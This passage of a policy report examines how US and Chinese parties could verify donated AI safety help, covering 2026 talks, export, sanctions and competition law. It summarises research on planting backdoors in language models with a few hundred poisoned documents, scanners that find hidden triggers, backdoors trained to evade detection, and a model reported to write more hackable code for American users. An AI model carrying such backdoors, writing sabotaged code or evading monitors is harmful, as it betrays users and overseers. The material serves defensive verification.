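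Cutting the connection does not prevent harm from the model's own output. Arghire (2026), in *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code*, reports that Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder wrote more vulnerable code for an American organisation than for a Chinese one. For an American defence contractor, the code was 19 per cent more likely to be hackable. A tester could easily miss a difference of that size. If 20 per cent of the programs a model wrote for Chinese customers had a serious flaw, and 23.8 per cent of those it wrote for Americans did, a tester would need about 1,850 programs for each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. The tester would also first have to think of comparing customers by nationality.

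### How little data it takes

A donor might also give training data, such as examples of how a model should refuse dangerous requests. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, measured how much bad data it takes to plant a back door. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. They wanted each model to produce gibberish whenever its prompt contained a particular phrase and to behave normally otherwise.

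Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison. Souly and colleagues found that success depended instead on the number of poisoned documents. A hundred were too few, but 250 worked at every model size tested. The largest models read over 20 times more clean text than the smallest, so the 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the training text for a model with 600 million parameters and 0.00016 per cent for one with 13 billion. The pattern was similar when the team added poisoned examples to the later training of existing models, where raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

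Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to plant, and a more complex one might need more documents. The team did not test whether the back door would survive the safety training that developers normally give a model before release. In smaller experiments with a different back door, further training on clean text slowly weakened it.

A recipient can partly protect itself by reading a random sample of the donated data. If 250 documents are bad, it has to check about 1.2 per cent of the collection to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. That is 12,000 documents in a collection of a million, which a small team could read in a few months, but 12 million in a collection of a billion, which only software could get through. The reader also has to be able to recognise a bad document. If the donation is a filter, the recipient would need to sample both what the filter lets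 through and what it removes.

### Scanning for an unknown trigger

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), by Microsoft researchers, describes a scanner that looks for back doors in open models. Models tend to memorise the examples that planted a back door, so the scanner extracts a large amount of text from the model, picks out recurring strings, and tests whether adding one of them to an ordinary question sharply changes the answer. It found 36 of 41 back doors that produced a fixed response and 5 of 6 that made a model write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models tested, the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as 20 per cent.

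A clean scan is less reassuring if a hostile donor may have studied the scanner and designed a back door to evade it. Suppose a recipient thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a donated model contains a back door. If the scanner catches 88 per cent of back doors, a clean result lowers the chance to about 1.3 per cent. If the scanner would catch the donor's back door only 30 per cent of the time, a clean result would lower the chance only to about 7 per cent. The scanner also needs the model's files, so it cannot check a model that the donor keeps on its own servers.

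*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) compares a suspect model with a trusted one. The researchers train the trusted model to reproduce the suspect's internal activity on ordinary questions. These questions do not set off the back door, so the trusted model never learns it, and the two models then differ most on questions close to the trigger. One suspect had a back door that reacted to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. Out of 518 groups of questions, the models differed most on the group about Harry Potter, so an investigator would know where to look. When the researchers trained this back door to avoid detection, it worked less than half the time.

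The researchers tested only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and they warn that a clean result does not prove that a model has no back door. The method can miss a trigger with no meaning, such as a random string of characters, because there are no related questions that would reveal it. It also requires a public model that the recipient is sure has no back door. The two rivals may find it hard to agree on one, because many of the best public models come from one of them.

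A recipient that finds a back door may be unable to remove it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) describes experiments in which a trigger made small models continue an English text in French or German. Some internal features were almost perfect indicators of the trigger but did not necessarily control the switch of language. Removing certain other features did suppress the switch. Rejecting the model would usually be safer than trying to repair it.

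Hardware is even harder to check, because the recipient often has to destroy a device to see inside it. A country that fears a kill switch, as Pakistan did, could ask for more devices than it needs and dismantle a random sample. If the donor has tampered with 5 devices out of 20, a recipient that dismantles 10 has a 98 per cent chance of opening at least one of the 5. If the donor has tampered with only one, the chance is 50 per cent. Engineers would still have to recognise the tampering.

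### Did the recipient use it?

The donor can most easily check whether the recipient has adopted its help when the recipient publishes its models. Suppose an American laboratory shares a method for teaching models to refuse dangerous requests, and keeps 500 test requests private. If a Chinese laboratory's next open model refuses 95 per cent of them, up from 80 per cent, the improvement is much too large to be chance. But the model may have improved by other means. To show that the donated method was responsible, the Chinese laboratory would have to train two versions of a model, one with the method and one without. This would be affordable for a small model but very expensive for a leading one.

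A good score on a published model also does not show how the laboratory protects the models it uses internally, which may be more capable. To check a monitor that watches internal AI agents, the donor could ask for a drill in which a tester plants harmless examples of rule-breaking among the agents' normal work and counts how many the monitor flags. The laboratory could switch the monitor on only for the drill, so drills would have to be frequent and unannounced. A laboratory that wants to keep its work secret may refuse them.

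### A safety test as a training target

American inspectors in Russia caught one minor diversion of aid because the wrong chemical was in containers they could find and count. A copied AI test can be stored on any computer, and misuse does not consume it.

A donor might share a test of hacking skill so that a rival can tell when a model has become dangerous and needs stronger protection. But Bucknall and colleagues warn that a developer trying to create that skill can also use the score to guide its work.

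Keeping some tasks private solves only part of this problem. As with a refusal test, a much lower score on the private tasks would suggest that the rival had trained its model on the shared ones. But if the model solves 65 per cent of the shared tasks and 63 per cent of the private ones, the donor cannot tell from the scores whether the rival trained it to hack in general and used the shared test to measure progress, or whether the model improved at everything.

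A donor can reduce the risk by limiting how often the rival gets results and how detailed they are. A developer that has the test can run it thousands of times during training and see which tasks each version fails. If it must send a finished model to an outside laboratory four times a year, and learns only whether each model is above an agreed danger level, it gets four yes-or-no answers a year. That is enough to decide which models need more protection but far too little to train on. The disadvantage is that the developer learns that a model is dangerous only after training is finished.

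### Remedies for mistrust

With open-source code, the recipient can read every line and build the program itself, so it knows that the program matches the code. This protects well against code that secretly sends data back to the donor, but less well against sabotage, because a deliberate flaw can look like an honest mistake. Bucknall and colleagues expect the difficulty of hiding a back door to vary greatly from one checking tool to another. Publishing the code also does not reveal what behavior is encoded in a model's weights, and it gives the donor no evidence of who uses the code or for what.

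A recipient can avoid the donor's code, chips and weights by building its own version from a description, as Russian engineers did with their warhead monitoring system, TOBOS. Chinese state media favour this approach. A People's Daily editorial on Claude Code, *Beware the 'Trojan horse' lurking in the era of AI* (2026), argues that real security requires "independent and controllable" capabilities throughout the hardware and software supply chains. But the description may be poor, and the recipient's engineers may make mistakes that the donor never sees and so cannot correct. The donor also has little evidence that the recipient built anything.

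The two sides could test a measure on a public model drawn by lot from an agreed list, so that the donor could not pick a model on which the measure works unusually well. They would learn whether the measure works on that model and how often it fails. The result might not hold for a larger model, and the test would miss a back door if nobody happened to use its trigger. A successful test also would not show that the recipient had installed the measure on its own models.

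Two teams could also build the same measure independently and compare results. If each team's filter misses 500 of 10,000 dangerous requests and their mistakes are unrelated, only about 25 requests get past both. Engineers can investigate any request that one filter stops and the other passes, which might expose a back door in one of them. But the filters may be less independent than they look. Townsend (2026), in *Think You’ve Eliminated Chinese AI?*, reports research by Cisco, the American networking company, which found that a country-of-origin label can hide which earlier models a model depends on and what behaviour it inherited from them. If half of each filter's misses came from the same earlier model, about 256 requests would get past both. Both teams would also repeat any mistake in the shared specification.

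A neutral laboratory that ran private tests for both sides could also examine a donor's software without revealing it to the recipient. Cohere's experience suggests that a competitor is a poor choice for this role, because its findings are easy to dismiss. The laboratory could publish a hash of the version it examined so the recipient could confirm it was installing the same one. Its verdict would cover only that version, however, and software changes quickly. The Claude Code versions in the Chinese warning span 106 version numbers, released over about three months, and a laboratory that spent a week on each would need two years to examine them all.

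In a staged exchange, the two sides start with help that is hard to misuse and continue only if the checks go well. Suppose there are four stages, worth 1, 2, 4 and 8 to the recipient, and that cheating doubles the value of a stage but ends the exchange. At the third stage, cheating brings 8, while staying honest to the end brings 4 + 8 = 12, so the recipient has a reason to stay honest. At the last stage, there are no later stages to lose, and cheating brings 16 instead of 8. Good conduct early on is therefore weak evidence of how the recipient will act at the final stage. A donor can avoid announcing a final stage, and should not save the most easily misused help for the end.

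### What each side would need to check

| Form of help | Recipient's checks | Donor's checks |
|---|---|---|
| Published method or standard | Whether it works on the recipient's own models | Scores of released models on private questions |
| Software tool | Source code, network traffic and every update | Whether internal teams use it, through unannounced drills |
| Training data or filter | A random sample of the data, and of what the filter passes and removes | Whether new models lack the dangerous knowledge, and what happens to the removed documents |
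| Trained model, such as a monitor | Scans of the weights, and behaviour without an internet connection | How many planted violations it catches, in repeated drills |
| Hardware | Randomly chosen devices, taken apart | Installation and upkeep, through repeated visits |
| Dangerous-capability test | Whether the tasks and scoring are sound, and whether running it exposes the model | Who can run it, how often, and how much detail they see |
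| Expert advice | Results of the recipient's own tests | Whether the recipient acted on it, and what the donor's experts disclosed |

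## 2026: American and Chinese talks, and the laws on what may be shared

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI risk in Geneva in May 2024 and published no joint statement. During President Trump's visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, the two governments agreed to start a new round of talks on AI safety, as Chow notes. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) credits the summit with a more pragmatic approach to AI. *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, from the American specialists' forum DigiChina, expresses less certainty about what the new channels will produce.

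### From Beijing to Shenzhen

Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, led the American side. In June he had said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). On 20 September he met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. They did not discuss chip export controls, and Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted the proposal (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*).

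Four days later, China's Commerce Ministry announced that Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng had held a first dialogue on AI. According to the statement, reported in Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*, the dialogue was part of the two countries' trade consultations. The officials who negotiate tariffs therefore also run the AI talks. It helps that they meet often, but a trade dispute could interrupt both the tariff and AI negotiations, and the current trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.

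The presidents sounded less eager than their negotiators. In a speech to the United Nations on 22 September, Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Roytburg 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). On the morning of 24 September he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. A few hours later, beside him at the White House, Xi said both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

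The summit nevertheless produced two commitments. China's foreign ministry said the leaders had agreed to "establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" and to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next session in November. The White House described the same two outcomes, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The White House also said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for all AI, but the Chinese ministry kept calling it AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two governments also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications.

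Neither government has published a definition of an "incident" or named the office that will answer the other side's call. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by The Straits Times, asked whether the term covers a stolen model, a break-in carried out with AI, or a market crash. A narrow definition could leave out the accidents that matter most, while a broad one would require each government to report embarrassing failures at its own companies.

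Bessent gave the fullest account of American plans on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also warned against "illusions" about the two countries' differences.

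Six days later the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* cites forecasts by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that rented overseas centres would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027 and smuggled chips another 7 per cent. Strict enforcement could therefore threaten up to about 40 per cent of the total. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures and said the restrictions broke the two leaders' understandings.

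Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that no major military operation should start without a human. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* did not find the pledge in any written statement released after the talks. The Chinese news agency Xinhua quoted Xi as saying only that the two countries should prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

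Even Bessent's account does not make clear what the pledge requires. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether a commander must confirm each strike or only approve the operation as a whole. It also notes that Xi and President Biden agreed in November 2024 that humans must control decisions to use nuclear weapons. That agreement was easier to interpret than the pledge Bessent describes, which covers far more operations.

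### The missing session

The two governments had confirmed that the next AI dialogue would take place on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report in Taiwan's United Daily News. It is unclear whether it did, because neither side appears to have published a result or announced a cancellation. The presidents had discussed AI in Shenzhen eight days before the planned date, but a meeting of leaders is a poor substitute for a working session on how to test models.

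Other news about American-Chinese relations was mixed. On 24 November China extended its suspension of a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but only until 27 January 2027. The next day Washington announced plans for new tariffs, including 20 per cent on China, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). On 30 November American agencies published a warning about the risks of doing business in China. China's Commerce Ministry called it a smear on 1 December and complained again about the limits on computing power, according to Global Times' *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’*.

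Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. By 5 December the position was roughly this:

| Subject | Status | Is it assistance? |
|---|---|---|
| Regular AI dialogue | Agreed in both governments' texts; one session held in September, the November one unconfirmed | Only if the experts give each other useful advice |
| Incident channel | Agreed in both governments' texts; no published definition or contact points | Yes, when it carries a warning the other side can act on |
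| Exchange of testing practices | Expected by Bessent; no published result | Yes |
| Human involvement in military decisions | Described by Bessent; in no written statement | No |

The military pledge is not assistance, because each side restrains its own forces and gives the other nothing. It might still prevent a war. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its enemies, so keeping the pledge could put the army at a disadvantage.

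The incident channel could carry two kinds of message. The first is a warning, for example about a software flaw that criminals are exploiting, which would help Chinese laboratories protect their models. The second is an admission, for example that American agents had accidentally broken into a Chinese network. A call from American officials admitting this might prevent retaliation and could help the victim respond sooner, but it would not make Chinese developers' own systems safer. Governments may be more reluctant to make the second kind of call, because it admits fault, and less likely to believe it, because an attacker would say the same thing.

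Testing is a more ambitious subject, and Bucknall and colleagues judged evaluations harder for rivals to share than written procedures. Bessent's phrase "best practices" could mean either. Officials could compare when a developer has to test a model and who can stop its release, without discussing how to get the best performance out of it. Discussing why a test missed a dangerous ability would be more useful but would also reveal more.

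### What holds each government back

American officials are afraid of losing their lead in AI. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve that lead. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that after Shenzhen, Bessent called the lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. On this view, safety depends mainly on who is ahead, so help that narrowed the gap would reduce safety.

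Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead has made him more willing to approve talks. If he is right, a strong new Chinese model could end that willingness, even if it made safety advice more valuable to both countries. Chan considers an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

Chinese officials worry that rules made in the name of safety will hold their country back. Pakistan, a founding member of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July with 29 countries, expressed this concern most clearly. Its foreign minister warned the UN Security Council in September that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology". Looser American chip controls were among Xi's main requests that week.

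The Chinese government accepted the incident channel within a week of Bessent's proposal, and has aimed its sharpest complaints at chip rules and sanctions instead. Leaving chips out of the talks probably made the channel easier to accept. But it is hard to keep the two issues separate when the Commerce Ministry, which speaks for the dialogue, is also threatening to retaliate over chips. A similar separation failed with Russia in 2014.

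### What American export law covers

Agreements between governments do not change what a company may share. The main American rules are the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department enforces and which cover information as well as goods. Under these rules, a company exports technology if it emails an unpublished design to someone in Beijing or explains it to them on a call. Showing the design in California to a Chinese citizen who is not a US permanent resident also counts as an export.

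Whether the company needs a licence depends on the information, the recipient and the intended use. Much ordinary software know-how can be shared with a civilian company in China without one. But the American government keeps an Entity List of organisations to which even ordinary items can't be sent without a licence, and in January 2025 it added Zhipu, the developer now known as Z.ai. Military uses face further restrictions. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned that Americans might need a licence to help train an AI model for a Chinese organisation if they knew the model was meant for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.

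US export regulations do not cover published information, even when a company on the Entity List reads it. Information counts as published if the public can obtain it, for example from an open website or a conference that anyone may attend, and pass it on without restriction. The regulations also do not cover fundamental research, meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and have not agreed to keep secret. A laboratory that intends to keep its results private cannot rely on this exception. Some encryption software has its own rules, and anyone who publishes its code may have to notify the government.

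Security specialists have some narrower exceptions. The controls on hacking technology exclude information exchanged to get a vulnerability fixed or to respond to a cyber incident. A Commerce Department rule revised in 2024 lets American companies share some unpublished technology with companies on the Entity List while developing a standard that they intend to publish. Without it, American engineers might not have been allowed to answer technical questions from Chinese members of standards committees.

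The law on exporting model weights is less settled. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration adopted a rule that would have required licences to export the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. In May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. Safety assistance seldom requires a donor to hand over its best model, so the rules on weights matter less than the rules on know-how.

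The chip restrictions of 16 November do affect one kind of help, lending a Chinese laboratory computing time for safety tests. Testing a large model thoroughly takes many advanced chips. A rented data centre outside China would have been an obvious place to run the tests, but the new rules were written to prevent this, whatever the purpose of the work.

### Sanctions

Sanctions can forbid dealings that export law allows. If the Treasury has fully blocked an organisation, Americans generally may not provide it with services, even free ones. The main sanctions statute protects the exchange of information such as books and articles, but the Treasury applies this protection to finished works and not to advice prepared for a particular client.

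Other sanctions are narrower. On 19 October 2026 the State Department penalised five Chinese organisations over the theft of AI trade secrets from Google. Ding Linwei, a Google engineer, had taken more than 2,000 pages and founded a company in China called Zhisuan. The measures bar Americans from investing in the five organisations or buying significant amounts of their debt, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). The investment ban does not itself prohibit talking to them, though The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* says the penalties may also include frozen assets and banking restrictions.

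Four of the five belong to the venture firm MiraclePlus, which denied investing in Zhisuan and said it had received no warning. A donor in a long project with a Chinese partner therefore has to recheck the lists before each stage, and would be wise to know who the partner's investors are.

### What Chinese law covers

China also controls what leaves the country. Since 2020, its catalogue of restricted technologies has included some AI techniques, such as personalised recommendation based on data analysis, which companies need government permission to export. Under the Data Security Law of 2021, developers need an official security assessment before sending "important data" abroad, and approval before giving data stored in China to foreign courts or police. A 2023 revision extended the counter-espionage law to documents and data that concern national security, but did not say precisely which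 ones do, so a Chinese engineer would have reason to hesitate before describing his laboratory's defences to an American.

China's rules on software flaws affect security warnings most directly. Since September 2021, a company that learns of a vulnerability in its own product has had to report it to the industry ministry within two days. The rules also forbid anyone to share details of an undisclosed vulnerability with foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's maker.

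If an American laboratory discovers a flaw in a Chinese program that it and its Chinese rivals both use, it can tell the Chinese maker. The maker must then tell the ministry, possibly before anyone has repaired the American laboratory's own copy. If a Chinese laboratory discovers a flaw in American software, it can tell the American company that makes it, but not an American AI developer that relies on it. The American laboratory could therefore lawfully warn the Chinese one in private, but a private warning in the other direction would often be unlawful. The government channel could get around this, since the ministry could pass on information that a company is not allowed to share.

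Companies may also break one country's law by obeying the other's. The United States warned on 30 November that companies could have their assets seized under new Chinese regulations for complying with American sanctions or export controls, and that managers might be unable to leave China, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي*. Beijing says the regulations are defensive and target no particular country. An American company with staff in Shanghai might still hesitate to start helping a Chinese laboratory if it could later be punished for stopping.

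### When competitors talk

Competition law also applies to these conversations, but its concern is different: that rivals may cooperate too much. In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Two developers can normally tell each other how a filter fails or how a thief got into a server. They should not discuss prices, customers or release dates, and lawyers often attend their meetings to keep them off these subjects.

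American antitrust law is fairly permissive about sharing security information. In 2014 the competition authorities said that properly designed exchanges about cyber threats were unlikely to cause concern, and a 2015 law exempted such exchanges between companies from antitrust rules. That law's original term ended in September 2025 and Congress has since extended it for short periods, so a company would have to check that it is still in force. The exemption does not cover most advice on AI safety, such as how to train a model to refuse dangerous requests.

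Agreements to delay a model are much riskier. Two laboratories break no competition law if each independently decides to delay a model until it passes a test. If they promise each other to delay, their customers go without a better product for a time, and a court may see an agreement to limit output. Safety is a weak defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had banned competitive bidding. The society argued that low prices would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court would not accept that competition itself was unsafe.

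Antitrust law complicates conditional help. Sharing a method in return for a promise to limit the recipient's training runs might reduce the danger of risk compensation, but a company that demanded this promise from a competitor would risk a lawsuit. Governments can make that bargain with less legal risk, or pass a law that permits companies to make it. A company can also ask the US Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a plan. China's Anti-Monopoly Law exempts some agreements to improve technology or unify standards if they do not seriously restrict competition and consumers share the benefit.

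### Publishing a refusal test

Suppose an American laboratory puts a refusal test on a public website, along with a scoring program and a paper explaining both.

Export law poses few problems for the laboratory. Because the test is published, any Chinese developer, including Z.ai, may download it. The laboratory can also send a draft to Chinese co-authors or reviewers first, as long as it intends to publish. Any encryption code in the scoring program should be checked against separate rules. Sanctions law exempts finished articles, and competition law is not an obstacle because the laboratory acted alone and asked for nothing in return.

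If a Z.ai engineer asks why the scoring program gives odd results in Chinese, a helpful reply could contain unpublished know-how, and sending it privately could require a licence. The laboratory can avoid this by posting the answer on the website, where others with the same problem can also see it. Any test requests that it holds back are not covered by the exception for published information while they remain private.

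### Advising a Chinese laboratory on security

Suppose Moonshot asks the same American laboratory how to protect an unreleased model, and two American engineers agree to meet Moonshot's staff in Singapore. Meeting in a third country does not change whether American law applies, because that depends on the information and the people involved.

The laboratory first has to check Moonshot, its owners and the people attending against the Entity List and the sanctions lists, and ask whether the model has a military use. Lawyers expect a careful exporter to investigate warning signs like the public accusation of distillation in September, and ignoring it would look bad in court, but the accusation does not by itself make advice illegal.

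If these checks raise no problem, the engineers can discuss published precautions, such as RAND's security levels, without a licence. They could probably also describe how their own laboratory limits the number of people with access to its weights. But sharing an unpublished design for an encrypted storage device would probably need a licence, and sharing tools for testing systems by breaking into them might too.

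Negative guidance would still fall under these rules, because even answering "no" could pass on unpublished know-how. Kissinger's officials had a president who could authorise an exception for the French, but a company engineer has no such protection. Deliberate violations of export law carry up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million.

A cautious laboratory could apply for a licence, but the government normally has up to 90 days to decide, or longer if agencies disagree. That wait might be acceptable for a workshop, but it would make a licence useless during a theft. In an emergency, the American laboratory could publish the warning, rely on the exception for cyber incidents if Moonshot is not on a restricted list, or tell its own government and ask it to use the incident channel. The last option depends on someone in Beijing answering and on both governments having agreed that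 a stolen model counts as an incident.

Moonshot's staff would need their own lawyers. To get useful advice, they would have to describe the laboratory's weak points to foreigners, and China's data and counter-espionage laws could make that dangerous for them personally. They would probably want written permission from a Chinese ministry first. Once both companies had permission, both governments would know about the meeting and have views on its agenda.
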